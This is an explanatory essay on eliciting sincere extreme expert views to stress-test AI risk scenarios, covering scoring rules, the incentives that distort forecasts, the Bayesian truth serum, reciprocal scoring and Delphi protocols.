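# Eliciting extreme but sincere expert views to stress-test AI scenarios

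## What it means to elicit extreme views, and what they are for

Expert elicitation is a structured way of asking experts to state their beliefs about something uncertain, usually as probabilities. Risk analysts use it where data are scarce. They have applied it to hazards such as earthquakes, volcanoes and climate change, and since the early 2020s to artificial intelligence (AI). Besides a best estimate, a planner worried about severe outcomes may want the views that lie far from the consensus and the probability that each expert gives to an extreme event. The planner can build a scenario from these answers and check whether a plan would survive it.

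Suppose a government planner asks fifty experts what share of a leading AI laboratory's research will be done by AI systems without human supervision by the end of 2030. Forty-seven answers fall between 30% and 70%, with an average of 50%. Two experts answer 99% and one answers 3%. The planner can discard these three answers, average them in, or build a scenario on them. Discarding them gives a mean of 50% and averaging them in gives 51%, a difference too small to change most plans. Only a scenario makes real use of the outliers, but it also gives one or two people out of fifty a large influence over what the department prepares for. Those people may be right, but they may also be careless or have something to sell.

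There is a good case for keeping extreme views. In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, a lecture drawing on many elicitations about climate and energy, Granger Morgan points out that an elicitation is usually meant to find the range of responsible expert judgment, not to poll experts, so the organisers should include every major perspective in the field. Morgan also prefers to display the answers side by side, since a combined distribution may represent nobody's judgment when experts work from different models of the science. Combining answers does the most damage when the result is fed into a non-linear model, whose output does not change in proportion to its input. Suppose the department needs emergency powers only once the share passes 90%. A combined estimate of 51% then implies that it will never need them, although two of its fifty experts expect that it will. Morgan's advice leaves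 open who decides which judgments count as responsible.

### Tail views and tail probabilities

"Extreme" can describe an expert's opinion or the event being forecast. A tail view is a belief far from what most informed respondents hold, whatever probability its holder gives it. The expert who answered 3% has one, and so would an expert who thought a widely feared disaster impossible. A tail probability is a small probability that a respondent assigns to an extreme outcome, and even the most conventional expert on the panel assigns many of them.

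Two more imaginary panels of fifty experts estimate the chance that AI causes some defined catastrophe by 2030. On the split panel, one expert says 60% and forty-nine say 1%, so the mean is (60 + 49 × 1) / 50, or 2.18%. On the uniform panel, everyone says about 2%. Someone who saw only the means would think the two panels held similar views. The medians are 1% and 2%, which makes the split panel look half as worried, and its geometric mean (the fiftieth root of the product of the answers) is about 1.1%. Which panel looks more worried therefore depends on the averaging rule.

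With the split panel, the planner would want to know what the 60% expert knows or assumes that the other forty-nine do not. Morgan's interview method is one way to find out. Morgan usually brings a junior colleague who has just reviewed the literature and can point out that an answer seems at odds with some research group's work. Sometimes the expert had forgotten that work and changes the answer. More often the expert knows it well and discounts it, for example because they doubt how the group calibrates its instruments. If the 60% expert had forgotten something, the tail view may disappear, and the panel's estimate falls to about 1%. If the expert has a reasoned objection, the planner has the beginnings of a scenario and perhaps a reason to change the weights. A plain average gives the outlier a weight of one in fifty. Raising that to one in five makes the estimate 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 1%,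 or 12.8%.

On the uniform panel, no single interview could move the estimate much, so the useful questions are about the number everybody shares. One is whether the experts mean 2% or "small, but I would not rule it out". Another is whether they would have given the same figure for a catastrophe ten times worse. A third is whether the fifty experts have separate reasons for their answer or have all read the same paper.

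Real panels can be messier than either of these. The 22 participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* formed two camps, one giving a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 and the other 0.12%. Any average of those two figures would represent neither camp's view. Consensus documents also obscure disagreement. *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks*, a study of two flame retardants, notes that experts often differ more widely than official risk assessments report, and lists the inclusion of views held by only one or two people as an advantage of elicitation. Morgan, in *Insights from work on expert elicitation and projections*, makes the same complaint about the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose agreed ranges may often be narrower than those its scientists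 give individually. Morgan proposes questioning each member of an author team separately before the team starts work on a joint statement.

### From a belief to a number

A subjective probability measures how strongly a person believes something, given all the evidence they have. Unlike a frequency, it can apply to something that happens only once, such as the year 2030. It is not arbitrary, because a person's probabilities must be consistent with each other. For example, an expert who gives 60% to a catastrophe by 2030 cannot give 40% to the same catastrophe by 2035. Morgan adds that when identical events repeat and data accumulate, the subjective probability should converge on the observed frequency.

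Words are a poor substitute for numerical probabilities. Members of the executive committee of the US Environmental Protection Agency's Science Advisory Board once assigned probabilities to the words proposed for the agency's cancer guidelines. Across this small group, the lowest probability that members would call "likely" varied by a factor of ten thousand, and the highest they would call "not likely" varied by a factor of more than a hundred thousand. The ranges for the two terms overlapped.

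Morgan uses an everyday example to show how an interviewer elicits numbers. A colleague who has often driven to the airport says the trip could take 45 minutes at most. Asked whether it has ever taken longer, the colleague recalls a 60-minute trip that led to a missed flight, and after another nudge raises the maximum to 65. The interviewer then asks for the minimum (between 25 and 30 minutes), next for the probability of various times in between, and only at the end for a best estimate, because people who start from one value tend to stay too close to it. The colleague's first maximum was 20 minutes too low, even for a familiar road, and remembering one bad day corrected most of the error. Morgan's question assumes normal traffic and excludes major accidents, ice storms and terrorist attacks. Excluding those cases is sensible for catching a plane, but a planner interested in severe outcomes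 would want to include them.

Some experts will not give a number. Morgan describes one who could not bring himself to state a probability. Such reluctance is common, and an article in Issues in Science and Technology reports it among intelligence analysts, climate scientists and, occasionally, weather forecasters. Pressing too hard would be a mistake, because an expert who gives a figure only to end the interview is not giving a sincere answer, meaning one they believe and would act on. Experts in the flame-retardant study wanted a box for "I don't know" or "out of my expertise", which they thought very different from "very low confidence". A planner can also ask for something other than a probability. Morgan has experts sort cards, each naming a factor that may influence the outcome, first by the strength of the influence and then by how much the factor adds to the uncertainty. For AI,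 Lohn (2026) argues more generally in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that analysts need not restrict themselves to probabilities, since there is so little evidence behind them. A reluctant expert may still be able to describe how things could go wrong, and that description is more useful than a number for building a scenario.

The planner also needs to judge how far to believe the probabilities that experts state. A person is well calibrated if about one in ten of the things they call 10% likely come true, and likewise for other probabilities. Most people are overconfident. Morgan summarises 21 studies with over 10,000 questions, using a "surprise index", the share of true values that fall outside a range meant to miss only 2% of them. People generally drew the range too narrowly. Physicists made the same mistake with the speed of light, where for more than two decades the error ranges on the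 recommended value left out the figure accepted today. The planner should therefore expect surprises more often than the panel does. This is no reason to favour the outliers, who may be just as overconfident about their 99% as the rest are about their 50%.

Bolger and Wright (2016), in *Use of expert knowledge to anticipate the future*, argue that experts judge uncertainty well to the extent that they can learn from outcomes and the task resembles their normal work. A weather forecaster can check a forecast the next day, but an expert who gives a 60% probability to a catastrophe by 2030 will see only one outcome, years later. If nothing happens, the expert can fairly reply that the forecast gave that outcome a 40% chance.

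### Scenarios, forecasts and stress tests

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, or how probable it is. A scenario is a connected account of how events could unfold, and its writer need not think it likely. Morgan distrusts the usual kind of scenario, a detailed storyline with no probability attached. Each added detail makes the story easier to picture, so readers think it more probable and find it harder to think of other routes to the same outcome. Yet each added detail makes the story less probable. For example, a story with three independent steps, each with a 50% chance, has a one in eight chance of coming true. A single exact path through a continuous range of futures has a probability of zero, so one can attach probabilities only to intervals, such as "more than 90% of research by 2030".

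The climate scientist Stephen Schneider concluded that scenarios without probabilities are of little use to people who must assess impacts, because they will work out implicit probabilities for themselves. This is a strong objection to treating a scenario as a guide to what is coming, but a weaker one to a stress test, which checks whether a plan or institution would hold up under severe conditions. An engineer who loads a bridge beyond any expected traffic is not predicting that load. *The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, offers five AI scenarios, ranging from a new slump in the field to an "intelligence explosion", chosen for plausibility and variety so that policymakers can test their policies against each. Probability matters later, when a planner has found a weakness and must decide how much to spend on fixing it.

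The planner with fifty answers can use an outlier's view in a stress test even if most experts do not agree with it. The outlier must be able to explain how the world gets to 99%, or to 3%, in enough detail to test the plan, and the explanation must be plausible, meaning that the evidence does not rule it out. Instead of storylines, Morgan proposes listing every development that might push a quantity high and every one that might push it low, then revising the lists under repeated criticism. Tail views are a natural source of entries for both lists.

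### Why AI makes this hard

Bolger and Wright argue that planners have to rely on expert judgment when the horizon is long, data are scarce and the environment is changing. All three conditions apply to AI risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance discussed how to estimate catastrophic risks, mainly from misuse of AI and partly from loss of control over it.

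The participants counted the checking and updating of risk models among the least developed parts of the field, partly because of a lack of past cases. Insurers can check a flood model against flood records, but the AI catastrophes that analysts model have not occurred, and nobody has documented the near misses well. Experts also struggle to give informed judgments without earlier data to calibrate on.

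Qualified people are also scarce, because estimating how much an AI model would help someone carry out a biological attack requires knowledge of both biology and AI. Superforecasters, generalists with a proven record in short-range forecasting tournaments, might fill some of the gap, but the participants left open whether they can handle questions this technical. With so few people to ask, a planner can hardly treat an outlier as one opinion among many.

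Most risk models describe one likely line of attack against one assumed defence at a single point in time, but attackers, defenders and AI systems all change quickly. The participants generally agreed that modellers should update their models when something substantive happens, such as the release of a much more capable AI model, and not only on a fixed schedule. Expert answers also become outdated, because a view that was extreme when the expert gave it may be ordinary a year later.

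### Four questions for the planner

The workshop described elicitation as partly a stopgap where tests fail to measure real-world risk, so the wording and order of the planner's questions matter a great deal.

Experts may not believe the answers they give. Jackson and colleagues observe that AI developers have commercial and geopolitical reasons to play down the risks of their systems. Organisations that fear legal liability or damage to their reputation may keep a worrying scenario to themselves, while other respondents may gain attention by sounding alarmed. One response is to use scoring rules, which reward honest probabilities.

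When a planner selects a source for being extreme, the selection can bring in error along with insight, which may make the scenario less plausible. But leaving out extreme views can lead planners to underestimate risk. The workshop warned that many current methods may give only a lower bound on risk, because their scenarios cover only a fraction of what could happen.

There may never be an acceptable way to test an expert's whole claim about a catastrophe, but experiments can test parts of it. Jackson and colleagues suggest trials that measure how much a novice hacker gains from access to an AI model. Analysts can then compare the result with the figure that the risk model assumed. An expert with an extreme view can often name a similarly testable step that should appear early if the view is right.

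## Theory: when an honest extreme report pays

Meteorologists developed proper scoring rules in the 1950s to encourage forecasters to give honest probabilities. A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a score or a payment, and it is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. A planner who doubts that experts mean what they say could pay them according to such a rule. This works well for a question that will be answered next month, but much less well for the remote and extreme events that stress tests examine.

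### How the two main scores work

Suppose an expert believes that an event has probability p and reports q. The Brier score, also called the quadratic score, is the squared distance between the report and the outcome x, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier loss = (x − q)²

The expert expects to lose (1 − q)² with probability p and q² with probability 1 − p. Adding these up gives

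p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The report q does not affect p(1 − p), and (q − p)² is zero only when q equals the belief p. The Brier score is therefore proper, and misreporting a belief increases the expected penalty by (q − p)².

Under the logarithmic score, the expert loses −ln q if the event happens and −ln(1 − q) if it does not. The expected loss is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q), and its slope in q is (q − p) / (q(1 − q)). The slope is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above p, so the expected loss is again smallest at q = p. Reporting q when the belief is p raises the expected loss by p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) nats.

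| Belief | Report | Expected cost, Brier | Expected cost, log (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.000081 | 0.0067 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.000081 | 0.0141 |
| 50% | 50.9% | 0.000081 | 0.00016 |
| 0.1% | 0% | 0.000001 | infinite |

The Brier score penalizes a tenfold exaggeration of a small risk no more than a trivial error near 50%. If the planner pays $1,000 × (1 − Brier loss), an expert who believes 0.1% and reports 1% expects to lose about 8 cents. An employee of an AI company who believes 1% and says 0.1% to protect the company loses the same amount. Someone who believes 1% and says 60% to get attention expects to lose $348. The Brier score therefore discourages experts from faking extreme views, but gives them almost no incentive to report tail probabilities honestly.

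The log score is more sensitive near zero, where the penalty for the tenfold exaggeration is about 40 times the penalty for the slip near 50%. This is why Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose log scores for tournaments about threats to humanity. If an event happens after a forecaster has called it impossible, the log score gives an infinite penalty. Unlike under the Brier score, the forecaster can never recover. No organiser can collect an infinite penalty, so a cash version would need a lowest permitted report, such as 0.01%.

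Some scholars would go further and penalize underestimates of existential risk more than overestimates, because an underestimate could be fatal. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock object that this would damage the forecasts' credibility. They would rather give policymakers unbiased numbers and let them decide how cautious to be. They also predict that people who think a threat is imminent will be the most willing to overstate it, and will insist that the higher figure is what they believe. A planner could not tell such a person from a sincere outlier from the number alone.

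### Why contests reward false extremes

Both proofs assume that experts care only about their expected score. Outside laboratories, organisers rarely pay by score. They usually rank the forecasters and reward those at the top (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021, *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*).

Suppose ten forecasters all believe an event has a 10% chance. Whoever comes closest to the outcome takes the whole prize, and ties split it. If everyone reports 10%, each gets a tenth of the prize. But if one forecaster drops to 0% while the others stay at 10%, that forecaster wins the whole prize if the event does not happen, which they all consider 90% likely. The others then have a reason to change their reports as well.

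Now suppose nine of them report 0% and one reports 100%. If the event does not happen, the nine share the prize, so each expects 0.9 × 1/9, or a tenth of it. If the event happens, the tenth forecaster wins the whole prize, so that forecaster expects 0.1 × 1, also a tenth. Nobody gains by switching sides. If the lone forecaster joined the majority, all ten would always tie, and each would still expect a tenth. A member of the majority who moved to 100% would expect only 0.1 × 1/2, or a twentieth.

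The planner sees nine sceptics and one expert who seems certain of disaster, although all ten hold the same moderate view. The average of their reports is still 10%, so the contest does no harm to a planner who only wants a combined estimate. In one theoretical model that Witkowski and colleagues cite, a simple average of gamed forecasts is more accurate than an average of honest ones. But a planner who builds a scenario on the 100% answer is using a belief that none of the experts holds.

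Forecasters may care about both their score and their rank. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, model two forecasters who receive a proper score and also want to beat each other. They find that a competitive forecaster should typically exaggerate towards zero or one. In an example from Witkowski and colleagues, a forecaster who believes an event is 80% likely faces a rival who reports 90%. By the forecaster's own estimate, an honest report of 80% has a 20% chance of winning, because it wins only if the event doesn't happen. Any report above 90% wins if the event happens, so it has an 80% chance. Such exaggeration can make well-calibrated forecasters look overconfident. Lichtendahl and Winkler note that a decision-maker can correct for it, but needs some idea of how much each forecaster wants to win.

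Real contestants do this. In 2017 Andrew Landgraf won a contest on the machine-learning platform Kaggle to predict the results of a college basketball tournament. Landgraf modelled both the games and the forecasts competitors were likely to submit, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a fixed rule for choosing the winner can always make honesty strictly the best policy. There are infinitely many possible reports but only a few possible winners, so many different reports must lead to the same result. Their remedy is a lottery based on *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (Kilgour and Gerchak, 2004), in which each forecaster receives the difference between their own score and the average score of the others. In the lottery, each of ten forecasters starts with a 10% chance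 of the prize, which rises or falls by a tenth of that difference. If all ten believe 10% and one reports 100% while the others report honestly, that forecaster's expected chance of winning falls from 10% to 1.9%. The lottery does not solve the problem of small probabilities, because reporting 1% instead of an honest 0.1% would lower the chance of winning by less than one in 100,000.

### Reputation can push the other way

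An expert survey may offer no prize and still work like a contest, if the one person who foresaw a surprise becomes famous. But experts may also fear looking foolish. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2004), in *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting*, compare the two motives in one model. Each forecaster combines public information μ with private evidence s, giving more weight to whichever is more precise. With precisions ν for the public information and τ for the private evidence, the honest forecast is

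(τs + νμ) / (τ + ν)

Suppose public information suggests that AI systems will do most of a laboratory's research by 2040, and an expert's private evidence alone suggests 2032. If both are equally precise, the honest forecast is 2036. In a winner-take-all contest with many forecasters, the expert does better by reporting an earlier date. That date is less likely to be right, but if it is, fewer rivals would share the prize.

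Now suppose the expert wants to seem well informed. If the expert forecasts 2036, evaluators who expect honesty can infer that the private evidence indicated 2032. But the expert thinks 2036 is the most likely date, and so would look better if evaluators inferred that the evidence had indicated 2036. A forecast of 2038 would lead them to infer this, so the wish to look accurate moves the forecast towards the consensus.

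Evaluators who understand this will stop taking forecasts at face value. Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2011), in *Forecasters’ Objectives and Strategies*, explain that an expert can then credibly convey the direction of their evidence but not its strength. The planner would learn that the expert expects an earlier date than most people do, but not how much earlier. Experts with both motives exaggerate or hold back depending on which motive is stronger, and they report honestly only if the two exactly balance.

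The evidence on which motive is stronger is mixed. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite work by Eric Zitzewitz that fits the contest theory. *Looking into Crystal Balls*, a laboratory experiment on reputation by Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, found that people reported more truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain, as the theory predicts. That is mildly encouraging for questions about AI. Marinovic and colleagues also discuss detecting strategic answers by comparing anonymous surveys with named ones, which a planner could easily do.

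Experts may also care what the planner does with their forecasts. In *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, Jain and Perchet (2026) model an expert whom a decision-maker trusts as long as the forecasts are calibrated. In their example, each day's weather repeats the previous day's with probability 80%, so an honest forecaster announces an 80% chance of rain after a wet day and 20% after a dry one. A forecaster who mixes the two kinds of day and announces only 60% and 40% can still be calibrated, but one who announces 100% and 0% cannot. In the long run, calibrated forecasts can be less extreme than the expert's beliefs but not more extreme. A good calibration record is therefore some protection against exaggerated forecasts, but it would not show whether an expert is hiding extreme beliefs.

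### Rewards that come late or never

Scoring also works only if both the payer and the expert are still around once the outcome is known. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives the example of a manager who asks for the chance that the firm will go bankrupt next quarter and promises to pay afterwards. The respondent gets nothing if the firm fails, so their best answer is zero. A global catastrophe creates the same problem. If the Brier score counts only when there is no catastrophe, an expert who believes the probability is p and reports q has an expected loss of (1 − p)q², which is smallest at q = 0 whatever the value of p. The log score has the same flaw.

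A lesser disaster might leave the payment with some value. If money is worth a fraction w as much after the disaster as it would be otherwise, the best report under the Brier score is wp / (wp + 1 − p), where p is the expert's actual probability of the disaster. If w is one tenth, an expert who believes 60% does best to report 13%, and one who believes 2% does best to report 0.2%. Paying for accuracy would then lead experts to report lower probabilities than they believe.

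Delay weakens incentives even when everyone survives. If all payments arrive on the same distant date, the scoring rule remains proper, because discounting multiplies every score by the same constant, which does not change the best report. But at a discount rate of 5% a year, the 8 cents an expert loses by reporting a false tail probability are worth about 2.4 cents today if the payment is 25 years away, which would hardly motivate the expert to spend an afternoon checking the estimate.

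When the organiser pays as soon as the event happens, impatience also distorts the answer. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, consider events that can happen early but cannot be ruled out until the deadline. Forecasters who prefer early rewards give extra weight to the case in which the event happens, so they overstate its probability. For example, if an expert believes that an event has a 10% chance and values a reward at the time of the event twice as much as one at the deadline, their best report under the Brier score is (0.1 + 0.1) / (1 + 0.1), or about 18%.

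Hoga and Lehmann looked for this effect in data from 202 active forecasters on Metaculus, a forecasting website that awards reputation points. Where events happened 30% of the time, the typical forecast was 32.9% for questions with a fixed date and 36.4% for questions that could resolve early. The gap remained when they compared forecasts by the same person and adjusted for topic. Forecasts were too low on a limited set of questions that asked whether an event would *not* happen, which fits impatience better than some other bias about events that can happen at any time. Most of the forecasts covered less than a year, and Hoga and Lehmann expect larger distortions over longer periods.

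Impatience therefore inflates forecasts of events that people will survive. Forecasts of events that people will not survive are biased downward, because no one could be paid for being right. Public attention also encourages exaggerated warnings. Hoga and Lehmann describe the "forecaster's dilemma", in which people look back at forecasts mainly after a disaster, so someone who always predicts calamity seems more accurate than a skilled forecaster.

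### The Bayesian truth serum

Some methods need no outcome, because they compare each answer with other people's answers. The best known is the Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Respondents choose an answer from a list and predict what share of the others will choose each one. Let x_k be the share who choose answer k, and g_k the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share. A respondent who chooses k and predicts a share y_j for each answer j receives

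ln(x_k / g_k) + Σ_j x_j ln(y_j / x_j)

The sum over j rewards accurate predictions, and reaches its maximum of zero when the predicted shares match the real ones. The expression ln(x_k / g_k) rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. (Prelec's full formula allows a different weight on the sum.)

Honesty is rewarded because people treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's. Suppose a large panel answers yes or no to the question "Is the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 above 10%?" Before considering their own opinions, all the experts think it equally likely that 30% or 10% of the panel believes the answer is yes. By Bayes' rule, an expert who believes the answer is yes will put the chance that the share is 30% at 75%, and predict that 25% of the panel will say yes. An expert who believes the answer is no will predict about 19%.

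If the true share is 30%, the typical prediction of about 20% is too low, so a yes earns 0.38 and a no earns −0.13. If the true share is 10%, a yes earns −0.66 and a no earns 0.11. An expert who believes yes expects to earn 0.12 from saying yes (0.75 × 0.38 − 0.25 × 0.66) and −0.07 from saying no. By the same calculation, an expert who believes no also expects to earn more by answering honestly.

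According to Lehmann, this requires a large panel, answers chosen from a fixed list, honesty from everyone else, and the same prior beliefs among all respondents. In practice, people's prior beliefs often differ widely. Respondents may also be able to earn at least as much by agreeing on a false answer.

The reasoning fails at its first step for a lone sincere dissenter, who knows that their opinion is not a sign that others share it. Suppose one expert out of fifty believes yes, and everyone correctly predicts a yes share of 2%. The dissenter's total score is then zero whether they tell the truth or lie. If the dissenter is well known and the others, expecting several like-minded colleagues, predict 5%, an honest yes earns about −0.9 and a false no about 0.03. If the others predict only 1%, an honest yes earns about 0.7. The dissenter's reward depends on how many dissenters other people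 expect. Somebody who guesses that the panel has underestimated that number could earn the reward by giving the dissenting answer without believing it.

A variant called choice-matching asks respondents a question that nobody can check, together with a related one that somebody can. Their pay depends on their own accuracy on the checkable question and on the accuracy of people who gave the same answer to the uncheckable one. Lehmann's example pairs fusion's share of world energy in 2100 with a fusion milestone in 2030. This suits dissenters better in one respect, because they need not think that others agree with them, only that those who do will predict the milestone well. But respondents must see the two questions as closely linked. In a Warsaw study that paired support for solar panels with donations to reforestation, only 54% of participants believed the two went together, and 25% thought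 the opposite. A dissenter whose answer nobody else gives also has no group to be matched with.

### Reciprocal scoring

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a simpler method. The organiser recruits forecasters with strong records, divides them into two groups and asks each person to predict the other group's median forecast. Closer predictions earn larger prizes. Participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) predicted one another's answers about AI in a similar way, and the expert survey LEAP has scored one of its AI questions this way.

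Forecasters could win by agreeing on an answer that took little effort. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie estimating deaths from pandemics over the next century. They can say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search or 500 million after serious work, and they win only if all three match. Any of the three answers is stable, because once everyone gives it, no one gains by switching. But if Bob and Charlie know that one of the group always does the work, and everybody expects serious work to lead to the same number, 500 million is the only stable answer.

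The expectation that careful people will agree is the weak point for a dissenter. In the formal model, a forecaster cares about the truth with weight α and about matching the others with weight π. In the corrected form that Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock give, the best report is

[α / (α + π)] × (own estimate) + [π / (α + π)] × (expected average of the others)

In the model, everyone receives unbiased evidence, so a forecaster's best guess about the others' average equals their own estimate, and honesty is optimal. But suppose an expert believes 60% and knows that the others will say 1%. If matching the others matters nine times as much as truth, this expert should report 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 1%, or 6.9%. An expert who cares only about the prize should report 1%.

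Karger and colleagues recognise that people may hide beliefs if they have private information or think the other group is biased. They recommend recruiting forecasters with proven records to address bias, and using large teams that share what they find to address private information. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Such teams help a dissenter whose view rests on an article that others have not read, but not one whose colleagues have read the article and found it unconvincing. Because the method uses the median to keep a few outliers from affecting the result, it is also poorly suited to finding out what outliers think.

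### Do these methods make people more truthful?

Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on 1,284 people recruited online in June 2021, who forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, such as temperatures, oil prices and COVID-19 cases. The researchers told one group that the five most accurate forecasters by Brier score would each win $100. They told the reciprocal-scoring group that the prizes would go to those whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of superforecasters, and they told a control group that winners would be drawn at random. On a standardised measure of error, where lower is better, the median was −0.53 with Brier scoring, −0.52 with reciprocal scoring and −0.34 in the control group. When the measure covered each participant's whole range of estimates, Brier scoring did slightly but significantly better than reciprocal scoring, at −0.61 against −0.51.

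Reciprocal scoring can make people try harder on questions that have ordinary answers. But Lehmann notes that participants were predicting the answers of experts they probably trusted more than themselves, which gave them a stronger reason to be honest than predicting their peers would have. An expert who thinks the rest of the panel is wrong is in nearly the opposite position, because they trust their own judgment more than the group's.

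In most tests of the Bayesian truth serum, researchers simply told participants that honest answers would earn the most, so they did not really test the formula. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method", and it works fairly well. In an experiment by Weaver and Prelec, people who had to pay gave 44% of their earnings to charity, while people answering hypothetically said they would give 77%. With the assurance, the hypothetical figure fell to 47%. In a study by Barrage and Lee, 40% voted for a real donation and 81% for a hypothetical one, and the assurance lowered the hypothetical figure only to 66%. In that study it affected only women and people new to experiments, which suggests it may work poorly on a panel of experienced experts. The assurance may also be untrue, since honesty earns the most only if everyone else is honest and the other assumptions hold.

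Results are less encouraging when participants can see how the payments work. Gao and colleagues had people play a repeated game with a related method, in which pay depended on matching other players' reports. The players soon settled on false answers that paid better, and people on a fixed wage were more truthful. Baillon and colleagues fully explained to participants a method called peer betting, in which respondents bet on one another's answers. These participants worked harder to get information than people without incentives, but less hard than people betting on the real outcome. In a separate study, a similar method had no effect on truthfulness.

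Reporting a donation or the temperature is very different from telling colleagues they are wrong about a catastrophe. Lehmann concludes that the evidence is still too weak to recommend these methods for science, policy or business, and considers direct scoring better wherever the truth will become known. The planner would do better to pay the expert who believes 60% for forecasts of early steps toward the catastrophe, each with a fixed date in the next year or two, than for guesses about what the rest of the panel will say.

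## Protocols that ask for the extremes

A planner who pays experts by a scoring rule still needs a protocol for asking the questions. Some established protocols ask outliers to explain their answers, and others weight those answers by how well the experts do on test questions. Depending on the protocol, the views of the two experts who answered 99% may be reported in a footnote, become a separate scenario or determine most of the final estimate.

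### Classical Delphi

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s and 1960s because forceful speakers in expert meetings often prevailed over people with better arguments. Gordon's *The Delphi Method* illustrates it with a panel forecasting when people will land on Mars. In the first questionnaire, each panellist gives a date without knowing who else is on the panel. The second questionnaire shows everyone the range of answers and asks the panellists with the earliest and latest dates to reconsider and give their reasons. Someone who expects a late landing might write that robots can do everything astronauts can. The organisers summarise these reasons, and the third questionnaire invites the whole panel to refute them and revise their dates. A fourth round presents the counterarguments and asks for final answers.

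Rowe and Wright write in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting* that an answer usually counts as extreme if it falls outside the middle half of the panel's answers. Under that rule, about half of any panel has to explain its answers. On the planner's panel of fifty, that would include about twenty people with ordinary views as well as the three outliers, so a stricter cut-off would be better for finding tail views. Rowe and Wright would rather ask everyone for reasons, because people who give the same number may have reached it in different ways.

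The organisers take the mean or median of the last round as the group's judgment. Rowe and Wright suggest the median, or a mean that leaves out the extreme values. An outlier's number therefore has almost no effect on the result, although the whole panel sees the outlier's reasons. Gordon considers the arguments for extreme positions a useful product in themselves. When panellists disagree about an input to a quantitative model, Gordon also suggests running the model with the extreme values to see whether the disagreement matters. This is close to a stress test, since the planner doesn't need to know which estimate is right if the plan works at both 3% and 99%.

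Delphi has a good record on central estimates. Rowe and Wright count twelve studies in which it beat a simple average of independent answers and two in which it did worse, and it beat ordinary meetings by five studies to one. These comparisons measure the accuracy of the group's answer, so a planner can't use them to judge how well Delphi handles outliers.

### Whether dissenters follow reasons or the majority

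If outliers change their answers after the first round, the planner needs to know why. Experts should revise their answers if they have learned something, but those who revise only because they dislike standing alone remove sincere views from the data.

*The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) reports ten experiments in which university students estimated facts such as how many votes John F. Kennedy won in Texas in 1960. After the first round, they saw the group's median and quartiles and could answer again. The median became more accurate on 89 questions and less accurate on 51, and stayed the same on 80. The further a student's answer was from the median, the more likely the student was to change it. Distance from the true answer had a much weaker effect. The median improved largely because the students who kept their answers had been more accurate to begin with, and the others moved towards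 them.

Dalkey found that the students' answers converged more than their accuracy justified. For a given amount of disagreement, the group's error was larger in the second round than in the first. A planner who treats the narrower spread after feedback as greater certainty will therefore underestimate the chance of extreme outcomes. In one experiment, Dalkey also asked students whose answers fell outside the middle half for their reasons and passed these on to the group. The resulting answers were no more accurate than a control group's.

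Students guessing at almanac facts have little reason to defend their answers and few arguments to offer. In a later experiment, Rowe and Wright gave some participants only the group's average, others only the group's reasons, and a third set neither. Those who saw reasons changed their forecasts least often, but their changes tended to be towards the truth. The other participants made larger changes that did not tend to improve their forecasts. This suggests that a planner should circulate the reasons first and hold back the average.

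Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, put every participant in a minority. They asked 252 people recruited online ten yes-or-no questions about events in the near future. After each answer, participants read between 6 and 18 earlier answers from other people, each with a reason, and two-thirds of these contradicted their own. Participants changed at most about one answer in ten, and the changes brought no net gain in accuracy. Seeing several different reasons instead of one repeated reason did not affect accuracy. Participants may have changed so few answers partly because the yes-or-no format did not let them move part of the way, as Dalkey's students could.

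*Policy experts' propensity to change their opinion along Delphi rounds* (Makkonen, Hujala and Uusivuori, 2016) studies a panel on farming and forestry policy whose members saw both numbers and arguments. The majority's position prompted panellists to change their minds, but those who reacted to the arguments in extreme terms kept their views. Representatives of interest groups were more persistent than other panellists. Persistence is therefore weak evidence of sincerity, since a lobbyist has reasons to keep a position whether or not they believe it.

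People do not always move towards the group. In Khodyakov and Chen's *Nature and Predictors of Response Changes in Modified-Delphi Panels*, panellists moved 28% of 1,846 responses towards the consensus and 19% away from it. *Vicarious thinking is a key driver of score change* reports 2,298 reasons that panellists in another survey gave for changing their scores. The most common, given 482 times, was that they had had time to reflect. Another 424 reasons involved thinking about other people's positions, and in 291 of those cases seeing others' scores had influenced the panellist.

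Anonymity removes some social pressure but not all of it. Bolger and Wright, in *Improving the Delphi process*, point out that panellists may still defer to the consensus, or take a colleague's confidence as a sign of status when it is a poor guide to expertise. Sackman (1975), in *Delphi Critique*, dismissed Delphi's consensus as a product of suggestion. That is too harsh, given how often the method improves accuracy. Still, the planner should keep the first-round answers, which experts gave before they knew what anyone else thought. If the expert who first answered 3% moves to 45% in the second round without giving a reason, the planner should ask for one before discarding the original answer.

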